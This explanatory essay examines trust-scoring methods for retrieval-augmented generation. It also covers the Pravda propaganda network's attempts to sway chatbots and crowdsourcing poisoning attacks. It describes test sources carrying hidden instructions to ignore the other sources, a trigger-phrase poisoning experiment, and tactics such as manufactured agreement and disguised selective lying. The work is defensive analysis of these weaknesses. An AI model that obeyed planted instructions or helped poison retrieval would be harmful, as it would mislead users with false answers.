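In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up documents before it answers a question. A search program finds passages that resemble the question, and the model bases its answer on them. Because the search measures relevance, a false article on the right subject can rank as high as a true one. ClaimTrust, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2025, also gives each document a trust score.

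ClaimTrust tests its method on 814 political news articles, each labelled real or fake, from a public dataset for detecting fake news. A program extracted 2,173 claims from the articles, and a small language model compared claims and labelled 965 relations between them as support or contradiction. Each relation links the articles that the two claims came from. The relations cover very few of the roughly 2.4 million possible pairs of claims, and the average article has only about 2.4 links, so many articles must have few neighbours or none.

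### The update and its fixed points

Untrusted articles start at 0.5 and trusted ones at 1. In each round, every article gets a new score:

new score = 0.15 × starting value + 0.85 × (1 + average score of supporters − average score of contradictors)/2

If an article has no supporters or no contradictors, the average for that group counts as 0. The "1 +" and the division by 2 keep the result between 0 and 1. The paper reports scores from a computer run, which converged at round 22. The formula can also be solved by hand, and we calculated the following figures ourselves.

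An untrusted article with no links scores 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.5. A trusted article with no links scores 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. The trusted article starts at 1, so it loses most of its advantage in the first round, although nothing has contradicted it.

Suppose that two untrusted articles support each other and have no other links. Both have the same score, x, so at the fixed point x = 0.5 + 0.425x. This gives x = 0.5/0.575, or 0.8696. Even if both articles were false, or one were a copy of the other, they would score far above an isolated trusted article. The value 0.8696 appears four times in the scores that Qian and colleagues print.

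An untrusted article scores only slightly higher when its support comes from a trusted article rather than an untrusted one. It scores 0.91 if it and a trusted article support each other, and 0.87 if its only supporter is another untrusted article.

The effect is clearer when articles conflict. Suppose a trusted article correctly gives 1925 as the year Dr Hall qualified, while two untrusted articles give 1931. The untrusted articles support each other and contradict the trusted one, which contradicts them both.

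| Round | Each untrusted article | Trusted article |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Fixed point | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The untrusted pair overtakes the trusted article in the second round and ends with more than twice its score. A language model that gave more weight to high-scoring documents would then answer 1931.

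### Why two articles are enough

The result is the same if a thousand articles give the wrong year. Each of them has 999 supporters instead of one, but the formula averages the supporters' scores, and the average of equal scores doesn't depend on how many there are. For the trusted article, the formula likewise subtracts the average score of the articles that contradict it, however many there are.

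One advantage over PageRank is that the third and later copies add nothing, whereas a spammer can gain in PageRank by building thousands of pages. Unlike in a simple vote, the correct answer can also win against any number of copies if one honest untrusted article agrees with the trusted one. When both give 1925, the two score 0.62 and 0.67, and all the articles that give 1931 fall to 0.39.

But averaging also weakens the trusted article's influence. If nine honest articles, rather than one, join the trusted article, the honest side's average score falls from 0.64 to 0.53, while the other side's rises from 0.39 to 0.48. The honest articles now get their support mostly from one another, and only one of the ten has the higher starting value.

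Two choices in the design let the false pair win.

The first is the low weight on starting values. At a damping factor of 0.85, a trusted start adds only 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075, more to a score than an untrusted start. At a damping factor of 0.5, the trusted article in the Hall example would outscore the other side by 0.64 to 0.45, and the two would tie at a damping factor of exactly two thirds.

The second is that ClaimTrust, unlike Yin and Tan's method, doesn't reset its anchors after each round, so a trusted article's score can fall like any other. If the program held the trusted article at 1, the two articles that contradict it would drop from 0.65 to 0.13.

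But resetting would not help with a pair that has no link to any anchor. Such a pair reaches 0.87 because the formula raises an article's score for any support, even from a low-scoring article. An untrusted article whose only supporter has a score of 0.1 gets 0.54, more than the 0.5 it would get with no supporter. Under the generic update in the first section, articles that start at 0.5 and support only each other stay at 0.5.

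### What the evaluation measured

Qian and colleagues compared a language model's answers with and without the trust scores, using two measures:

| Measure | Without trust scores | With trust scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the reference | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quality rating by a language model | 0.365 | 0.406 |

The first measure shows no improvement, although the paper's conclusion describes a gain in accuracy. The measure is also a poor test, because a correct answer can fail to match if it is worded differently. Only 1.5% of answers match under either condition, so the measure can hardly detect a benefit or a harm.

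The second measure rose by about 0.04. A language model may give a higher rating to an answer that is clearer, longer or more confident, so the increase doesn't show that more of the answers were true. If the rating model has learned the same falsehoods as the answering model, it may even give higher ratings to answers that repeat them.

The dataset labels every article as real or fake, so a more direct test would have been to measure how often a real article outranked a fake one. ClaimTrust reports that verified documents score higher, but gives no accuracy figure against the labels. Verified documents would score somewhat higher in any case, because they start at 1. A test of whether the propagation works would treat some of the real articles as untrusted and check whether they still score above the fake ones.

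### Sources that vouch for themselves

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses Reid's example to explain what William Alston called an epistemically circular argument, which defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from the same source.

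Jonathan Vogel gave a less obvious case in 2000, which *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has a record of ten successes and no failures, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. She would have the same record with a broken gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the believer has no evidence against it. If the gauge works, each of Roxanne's steps seems to be justified under the theory, and so does her conclusion.

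Something similar happens to the two untrusted articles in ClaimTrust. In the first round, each rises from 0.50 to 0.71 because the other agrees with it. That agreement may be real evidence if the writers worked independently. The rest of the rise, from 0.71 to 0.87, happens because the supporter's own score has gone up, which it did only because of the article it supports. A single article that counted as its own supporter would also score 0.87, which is close to asking Reid's man to vouch for himself.

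Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to use a source to judge itself. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* agrees that it is dogmatic to call a witness reliable just because the witness claims to be. But it argues that if a witness has given a rich body of testimony, we can use that testimony critically to judge how reliable they are. Unlike Roxanne's test of her gauge, this test can be failed, because a liar's long story may contradict itself or clash with known facts.

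*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with some qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to check itself. This suggests that the mistake is relying on a questionable source in the first place. ClaimTrust relies on such sources from the first round, when an article with a score of 0.5, about which nothing is known, raises the score of every article it supports.

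### Keeping the anchors in the calculation

The newest system of this kind, Li and Chen's TrustPropRAG, gets its anchors from users' feedback. The program minimises a quantity that includes this feedback, so the feedback affects the scores throughout the calculation. In the Hall example, suppose users have marked the 1925 article as reliable. A score near 1 for that article and near 0 for the other two then fits every link and the feedback perfectly. The false pair's support for each other doesn't raise their scores, because two scores near 0 agree as well as two scores near 1.

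The weak point is still a group of documents with no feedback and no links to the rest, because its final scores depend on its starting scores. The program sets the starting scores from the links, so a document starts high if it has many strong supporting links and low if it has many contradictions. If the members of such a group all support each other equally, they keep their starting scores. A larger group also starts higher, because each member has more supporting links. If users have given feedback on a random 30% of documents, a group of five has a 17% chance of having received none, and if they have given feedback on only 10%, the chance is 59%.

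Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three general-knowledge question sets. For half the questions, they added fluent documents that argued for a wrong answer. When the program chose five documents by relevance alone, between 38% and 57% of them were factual, depending on the questions and the search method. With trust scores and feedback on 30% of the documents, the share rose to between 77% and 96%.

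One comparison separates the effect of propagation from that of the feedback itself. It used two of the question sets and the model GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Factual documents in the top five | Answers containing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 51% | 31% |
| Feedback without propagation | 62% | 36% |
| Feedback spread over links between texts | 79% | 44% |
| Links between documents from the same source added | 92% | 49% |

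This is good evidence that spreading the feedback helps. Most of the gain remains when the only links are those a program found by comparing texts. The last row is less convincing. The two question sets didn't record where documents came from, so Li and Chen made up sources and put true and false documents in separate ones. Feedback on one document therefore revealed whether every other document from its source was true. A real website can publish nine accurate articles and one false one, and linking articles by source would then raise the false article's score.

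Even when 40% of the feedback was wrong, the system did better than it did with no feedback. But those errors were random, and an attacker would concentrate on the documents that influence the most other documents.

### Scoring sources on claims they didn't write

Users' feedback isn't available for a news story that broke an hour ago. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method with no anchors at all, intended for search engines that answer with a written summary. It adapts peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, works as follows:

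1. Divide the retrieved sources at random into two groups. A language model summarises each group and splits the summary into single claims.
2. For each source, record whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim from the other group's summary.
3. Compare the source's responses with those of every other source. Its score is how often the two agree about the same claim, minus how often they agree when each is responding to a different claim.
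4. Drop the sources that score below a threshold and write the final summary from the rest.

The researchers call the first two steps leave-one-out scoring, because a source has no part in writing the claims used to judge it. It therefore can't fill them with easy facts, as a website could under Knowledge-Based Trust. Every other source counts equally whatever its own score, and scores aren't repeatedly averaged, so two sources can't keep raising each other's scores.

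The subtraction in the third step is meant to remove agreement that has nothing to do with the content of the claims. Suppose half of the claims are true and every source responds to all of them. We can work out the score that two sources would earn from each other under three strategies:

| Both sources | Agree on the same claim | Agree on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim and are right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
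| Contradict every claim | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follow the same press release, which supports half of the claims and contradicts the rest | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The second pair agrees perfectly but earns nothing, because its responses would match no matter which claims it was judging. The third pair earns the most, even if the press release is false.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is unavoidable. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student has to read an essay to judge it properly, but can see its length and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. If all the students grade by such features, they agree more closely than if they had read the essays, and with less work. A scoring rule that uses only the students' reports, with no prior knowledge of how their observations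 are distributed, can't distinguish these grades from grades based on reading, so it can't guarantee that honest work earns the highest score. The proof covers the method that Jiang and colleagues adapted.

Gao and colleagues suggest using a few trusted graders as anchors. A teaching assistant grades a random sample of the essays, and students earn rewards for agreeing with the assistant on those and a fixed reward for the rest. The researchers proved that, for all the suitable peer-prediction methods they knew of, adding comparisons with other students' reports means the assistant has to grade more essays.

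Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that sources make errors independently and are informative on average. Their guarantee that honesty is rewarded depends on this assumption. They tested the system on about 2,400 questions from two datasets, with seven sources for each question. Four were detailed rewrites of a correct passage and one was a short correct answer. The other two argued for the same wrong answer, and one contained hidden instructions for the language model to ignore the other sources. The table shows how often the final summary gave the right answer.

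| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Same, with an instruction to use only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rebuilt from claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but five of the seven sources supported the truth. The majority methods probably did badly because a language model first summarised all seven sources, including the one with hidden instructions. Once the model had followed those instructions, the summary no longer contained the correct claims, so a vote could not select them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad sources before the model writes anything.

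The four detailed sources were also rewrites of a single passage, so they agreed because they had the same origin. The method gave them the highest scores, about 0.11 on Natural Questions, and there is no reason to expect it to score four rewrites of a false passage any lower. The short correct source averaged only 0.04, below the threshold of 0.06, because it didn't address most of the claims.

In another test, four sources that contradicted every claim outnumbered the truthful ones. Under simple majority scoring, these four scored about 0.93 each, the truthful sources scored below zero, and only 9.5% of the summaries were right. The new method scored the four at almost zero, and 74.2% of the summaries were right. This confirms that the subtraction works against sources that always give the same response. A ring of websites with a detailed false story would behave more like the pair with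 the press release.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page for each question. Their method answered 65.9% correctly, compared with 46.3% for the best alternative, a difference of about eight questions. The pages with hidden instructions scored 0.021 on average. Other deceptive pages scored 0.047, barely below the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049. The researchers acknowledge that their method provides no basis for preferring one source over ten that state the opposite. They suggest removing near-duplicates first and giving more weight to reputable sources, which would bring back anchors.

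### Checking claims before passing trust on

Roxanne could have tested her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle et al., 2026) applies the same kind of check to scientific papers. Its system looks for outside evidence about each claim before the claim can affect any other.

A language model first turns a paper into a graph of up to 16 short excerpts, each with a role such as hypothesis, method, evidence or conclusion. Links run from hypotheses through the evidence to conclusions, and the program rejects any graph that contains a loop. This prevents excerpts from supporting each other, even indirectly, whereas ClaimTrust allows such circular support.

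AI agents then search the web for each excerpt and rate it on six qualities, including the credibility of the sources they find, the strength of the evidence and the soundness of the method. An excerpt's trust combines its own rating with trust from the excerpts it depends on, called its parents. In the simplest setting, each parent contributes its trust multiplied by the confidence of the link. If two parents have trust of 0.9 and 0.2 and both links have confidence of 0.8, they contribute 0.72 and 0.16. The program can use the average, 0.44, or only the lower value, 0.16, so that a conclusion is no stronger than its weakest premise. A separate step, called trust gating, lowers the confidence of any link from a badly rated parent.

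Oddly, a surprising hypothesis with little support on the web would lower trust in the evidence the paper offers for it, because hypotheses come first in the order of the links.

Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the system on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that were already labeled good, neutral or bad. Given a random good paper and a random bad one, the system scored the good one higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between the scores and the three labels was moderate, at about 0.40.

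These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the system settings that best matched the labels of the same 104 papers. A last round of tuning raised the result from 75.9% to 76.6%, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. They didn't compare the system with other methods, such as asking a language model to rate the whole paper. The results also don't separate the effect of passing trust along the links from the effect of the web searches, so the searches might work as well without the graph.

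The outside checks took 65 minutes and cost about $0.15 for a typical paper. ClaimTrust's formula takes almost no time by comparison, because it uses links that a model has already labelled.

A web search can also reintroduce circular support. If an agent looks up a claim and finds news stories based on the paper's own press release, the stories will agree with the claim but add no independent evidence for it. The agents judge credibility partly by a page's domain and place of publication, so they would count a respected newspaper that repeated the press release as strong confirmation.

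## The Pravda network: false material reaching trusted references

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish the same material under many names and in dozens of languages. A web search may therefore find several pages that agree only because they copied the same text. (Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site, isn't part of it.)

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst on *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), which also links the network to a Crimean company.

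The sites copy nearly all their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and CheckFirst has collected more than 15 million. But one of the main English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

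The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to influence language models rather than human readers. At a Moscow conference in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living there, said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is evidence that propagandists hope to influence AI, but not that they have succeeded.

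False material can reach a model's answers through manufactured agreement, in which many copies of a story look like independent confirmation. It can also reach them through anchor poisoning, in which a reference that people or systems already trust cites the network's sites or repeats their claims.

### Copies and data voids

Manufactured agreement is dependence between sources that someone has created on purpose. Dong and colleagues' copy detection can discount it, but only by comparing sources across many questions. A chatbot that reads only ten search results about one question can't do that.

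The copies matter more when few other pages cover the subject. Suppose 150 of the network's sites carry a false story and a search returns ten matching pages at random. On average, the network supplies about half a page of the ten if 3,000 other pages cover the subject, but more than nine if only ten others do. Real search engines favour established sites and filter out some duplicates, so the network's share would usually be smaller, but it would still be largest on subjects with little other coverage.

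Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. An invented event starts as a data void because reliable outlets have nothing to report until someone debunks it. In a NewsGuard test that Euronews (2025) describes, six chatbots repeated as fact a false claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio, and several of the chatbots linked to Pravda sites.

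Paywalls create other gaps. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media are free.

### Links from Wikipedia

Wikipedia is close to being an anchor for language models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the text collected for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, but made up 3% of the text used to train it. The developers therefore gave Wikipedia about five times the weight that its share of the collected text would have given it.

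DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia, which has roughly seven million articles, had 133. Editors added links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

These counts show that Wikipedia's volunteer editors used the sites as sources, but not how many false claims reached its articles. Many of the Russian-language entries were about people, regional politics and local events, and a copied report of a local election result may well be accurate. The researchers describe the pattern of links as strategic, but they don't establish who added the links or why.

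A link can also appear in a rebuttal. The researchers found links to the network in 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, and most of these notes were debunking something. A program that treated every link as support would mistake these rebuttals for endorsements.

Still, a link from a trusted reference can help a bad page a lot, as agreement with the anchor did in the Hall archive. Wikipedia reduces the effect on search rankings by tagging its outgoing links so that search engines needn't pass on trust, but the tag doesn't protect a reader who follows the footnote and takes the site for a normal newspaper. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports in *Link by link* that hundreds of web pages outside Wikipedia also cite the network.

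### Has the material reached training data?

The network's pages can also reach a model directly, through the web archives that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

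The researchers couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages. The large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they tried older Russian material instead. They gave the model the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.

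But the model couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The model's developers may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

A model that can recite an article won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when answering a question. There is better evidence that state media in general affects models' answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in Nature that state-controlled media in the training data influences how models talk about politics.

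DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. It is probably much harder to plant a false belief about a war that many thousands of other documents describe.

Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports doing this with the Pravda network. An exclusion list is a set of negative anchors, and it goes out of date quickly because the network keeps adding domains. NewsGuard points out that it also doesn't remove the original sources of the stories.

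### Why the chatbot audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

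NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's false stories, and some answers that cited the network refuted the claim. The chatbots may therefore have gotten many of the repeated claims from other sources, or accepted the premise of the question.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They asked four chatbots 13 neutral questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Copilot gave 28 of the answers that cited the network and Grok gave the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

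No chatbot cited the network in answer to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited the network because good sources were scarce, not because the models had been successfully manipulated.

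The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but one of NewsGuard's prompts asked why he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. They also ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a search for the same claims might have found NewsGuard's rebuttals.

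Both samples contain several hundred answers, but one covers only 13 questions and the other about 15 claims. Each therefore provides far fewer than several hundred independent observations, and choosing a few different questions or claims could have changed either result considerably.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But indiscriminate copying will fill data voids even if it doesn't target them. Their results are good evidence that propaganda has not widely corrupted chatbots' answers, but weaker evidence that the flooding has no effect, because flooding should work best where good sources are scarce.

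Audits from 2026 cover newer models, and their results vary just as widely. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by Demos, a British think tank, that examined claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit, in which a program generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news and put them to five models.

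| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, some in leading or malicious prompts | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral questions | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims from one Russian foundation | 3,000 | about 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | claims in data voids | 256 | about 70% repeated the claim, 27% presented it as true |
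| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | propaganda narratives and ordinary news | nearly 90,000 | under 10% matched the propaganda, even on questions drawn from it |

GDI's 70% and the other audit's figure of under 10% measure different things. GDI chose subjects on which a search would find mostly Russian state-aligned sites, and it counted any answer that repeated the claim, including those that named the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked eight times, sometimes said there was no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact.

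Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to how models answer a broad range of questions about the war. GDI's result shows how much worse they do on questions that fall in a data void. None of these audits measures how often real users ask such questions, so we can't combine the two results into an estimate of overall risk.

The choice of measure also affects which chatbot looks best. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A developer who trained a model only to avoid bad citations could improve its citation score without making its answers more accurate. GDI got a similar result when it blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, 30 of 34 answers drew on searches that returned those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers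 that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

### False contributors who are usually right

The audits can't show what would happen if the same sites behaved differently. Controlled experiments on truth discovery can, because the researchers decide which contributors lie. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied websites that pay workers to rate things, such as how positive or negative a document is. One of the methods they attacked, known as CRH, repeats two steps:

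1. Set each document's rating to the weighted average of the workers' answers.
2. Set each worker's weight to ln(all workers' total squared distance from the ratings / this worker's squared distance).

A worker whose ratings are usually close to the group's therefore gets a large weight. This works well against careless workers, but someone who wants to falsify one rating can get a large weight by agreeing with the group on everything else.

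Suppose ten workers rate 100 documents on a scale from −100 to 100. Nine are honest, and their answers are typically 10 points from the group's rating. The tenth gives a false answer 50 points above the honest average.

| The tenth worker | Weight compared with an honest worker | Change in each falsified rating |
|---|---|---|
| counts equally in a plain average | 1 | 5 points |
| lies about all 100 documents | 0.09 | 0.5 points |
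| lies about one and matches the group on 99 | 1.8 | 8.3 points |

CRH almost ignores a worker who always lies, but it gives one who lies selectively more influence than a plain average would. In *Attack under Disguise* (2018), Miao and colleagues had studied this kind of disguise for workers who choose labels instead of numbers. Some of the copiers that Dong and colleagues simulated succeeded in a similar way.

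Fang and colleagues tested their attack on real ratings of 700 documents by 38 workers, with ten workers per document. They added about four false workers, making up 10% of the total, and calculated the answers that would do the most damage. The average squared error rose to 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of just under 10 points on the 200-point scale, so the attackers could distort the ratings noticeably but not set them at will. The strongest version of the attack also assumes that the attacker can see all the honest workers' answers.

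The researchers tested two defences, and both reduced the error substantially. The first divides each document's workers into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of those averages. The second estimates how much each worker influences the result and removes those who look suspicious. The median is reliable only while honest workers control most of the groups. In a data void, false contributors may supply most of the material, which would make the median false too.

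No one has shown that the Pravda sites earn trust in this way. But if a site copied regional news accurately most of the time, a method like CRH would give it a high weight, which would also apply to its occasional invented stories.

### The Brazilian aardvark

A trusted reference can also be corrupted by accident, and the error can then seem to be confirmed by sources that repeated it. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up. Eric Randall's 2014 New Yorker article, *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, reports that the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book published by the University of Chicago had used the name, and that the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence for it.

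A journalist can reasonably look up an animal in an encyclopedia, and an encyclopedia can reasonably accept a national newspaper as a source. But if the newspaper got the name from Wikipedia, directly or through another website, its article added no evidence and the support is circular, as it was for the promoted claims in Yin and Tan's method. If a Wikipedia editor had deleted the name, another could have restored it and cited the Telegraph in good faith.

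The joke differs from most false claims because a nickname becomes real once enough people use it, whereas a false date of birth would still be false no matter how many newspapers printed it.

Randall could trace the name to Breves because a web search found no use of it before the edit. The agreement graphs in the earlier sections don't record when each source first made a claim, so they would show the Telegraph and Wikipedia supporting each other. With dates, a program could at least detect that the Telegraph article appeared two years after the Wikipedia sentence it supposedly supported, and look for an older source.

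## Community Notes: rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes system, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write notes on posts they think are misleading. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule is meant to discount agreement between people who would have agreed anyway, since a thousand approvals from one political camp may show only that the camp is large. The system has no anchors, because nobody checks notes in advance.

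### How the score works

The model in *Birdwatch* (2022) predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A program chooses the numbers on the right that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. Without being given anyone's side, it learns whatever division best accounts for how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. On X, that division closely matches politics, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

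A note's helpfulness has to be high when both sides like it, because no viewpoint explains the approval. If only one side likes it, the viewpoint term can account for most of its ratings, and its helpfulness stays low. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the thresholds as a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. A note must also pass several smaller checks.

The program also penalises large values for helpfulness and viewpoint, and the penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness, so when either could explain the ratings, the program tends to attribute them to viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that the helpfulness penalty has the same effect as giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, which real ratings must outweigh.

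### Fifty approvals that hardly count

Suppose the raters on the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1, and each would rate a note with no helpfulness or viewpoint of its own 0.3 on average. With those figures fixed, we can use X's penalties to work out the scores of two notes.

| | Approvals, first side | Approvals, second side | Score without viewpoints | Score with viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
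| Note A | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Note A, with 50 more approvals from the first side | 100 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Note A, if five on the second side change their minds | 50 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Note A has more approvals than Note B (52 against 34) and a slightly higher approval rate, so it would win a plain vote. With the viewpoint term, only Note B passes the 0.40 threshold. Doubling Note A's supporters on the first side hardly changes its score, but the note would be shown if five raters on the second side switched to approving it.

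This removes one way a majority can entrench itself. Under Sums, two copiers drove an accurate source's trust towards zero because they outnumbered it. Under Community Notes, the larger side can't get a note shown by adding more members. The smaller side can't get its own notes shown alone either; it can only block the larger side's notes, whether or not they are true.

### What both sides can get wrong

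Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because political bias is less likely to explain it. But it doesn't protect against errors unrelated to politics. If a doctored photograph fools 85% of the raters on each side, a note that relies on it scores 0.45, the same as Note B.

The system also measures only one kind of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X gives each rater and note a single viewpoint number to avoid overfitting, although X expects to add more as its data grow. Raters on the left and right may agree about a foreign country because almost none of them live there, and the system would count this as broad consensus.

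The five converts in the example could also be fake accounts. Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically placed accounts can fake agreement across party lines, and simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives every rater equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoints. The paper proposes adding an estimate of each rater's quality.

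True notes can fail simply because the subject is divisive. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and both people and AI systems wrote notes correcting it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of the notes passed.

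R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, and points out that the other side may not have rated them at all, which is different from objecting. In R Street's data from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 5.7% of human-written notes about politics and 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment.

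### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes that people do see seem to be accurate, at least on medical subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Such notes can draw on a large body of published research, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for notes on a rumour about an ongoing election.

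Coverage is much worse. Laprevotte reports that X shows only about 9% of all notes. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that 88% were still marked "Needs More Ratings", and that this share had barely changed in three years. Meta, which uses a related system, published 6% of its proposed notes and judged the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

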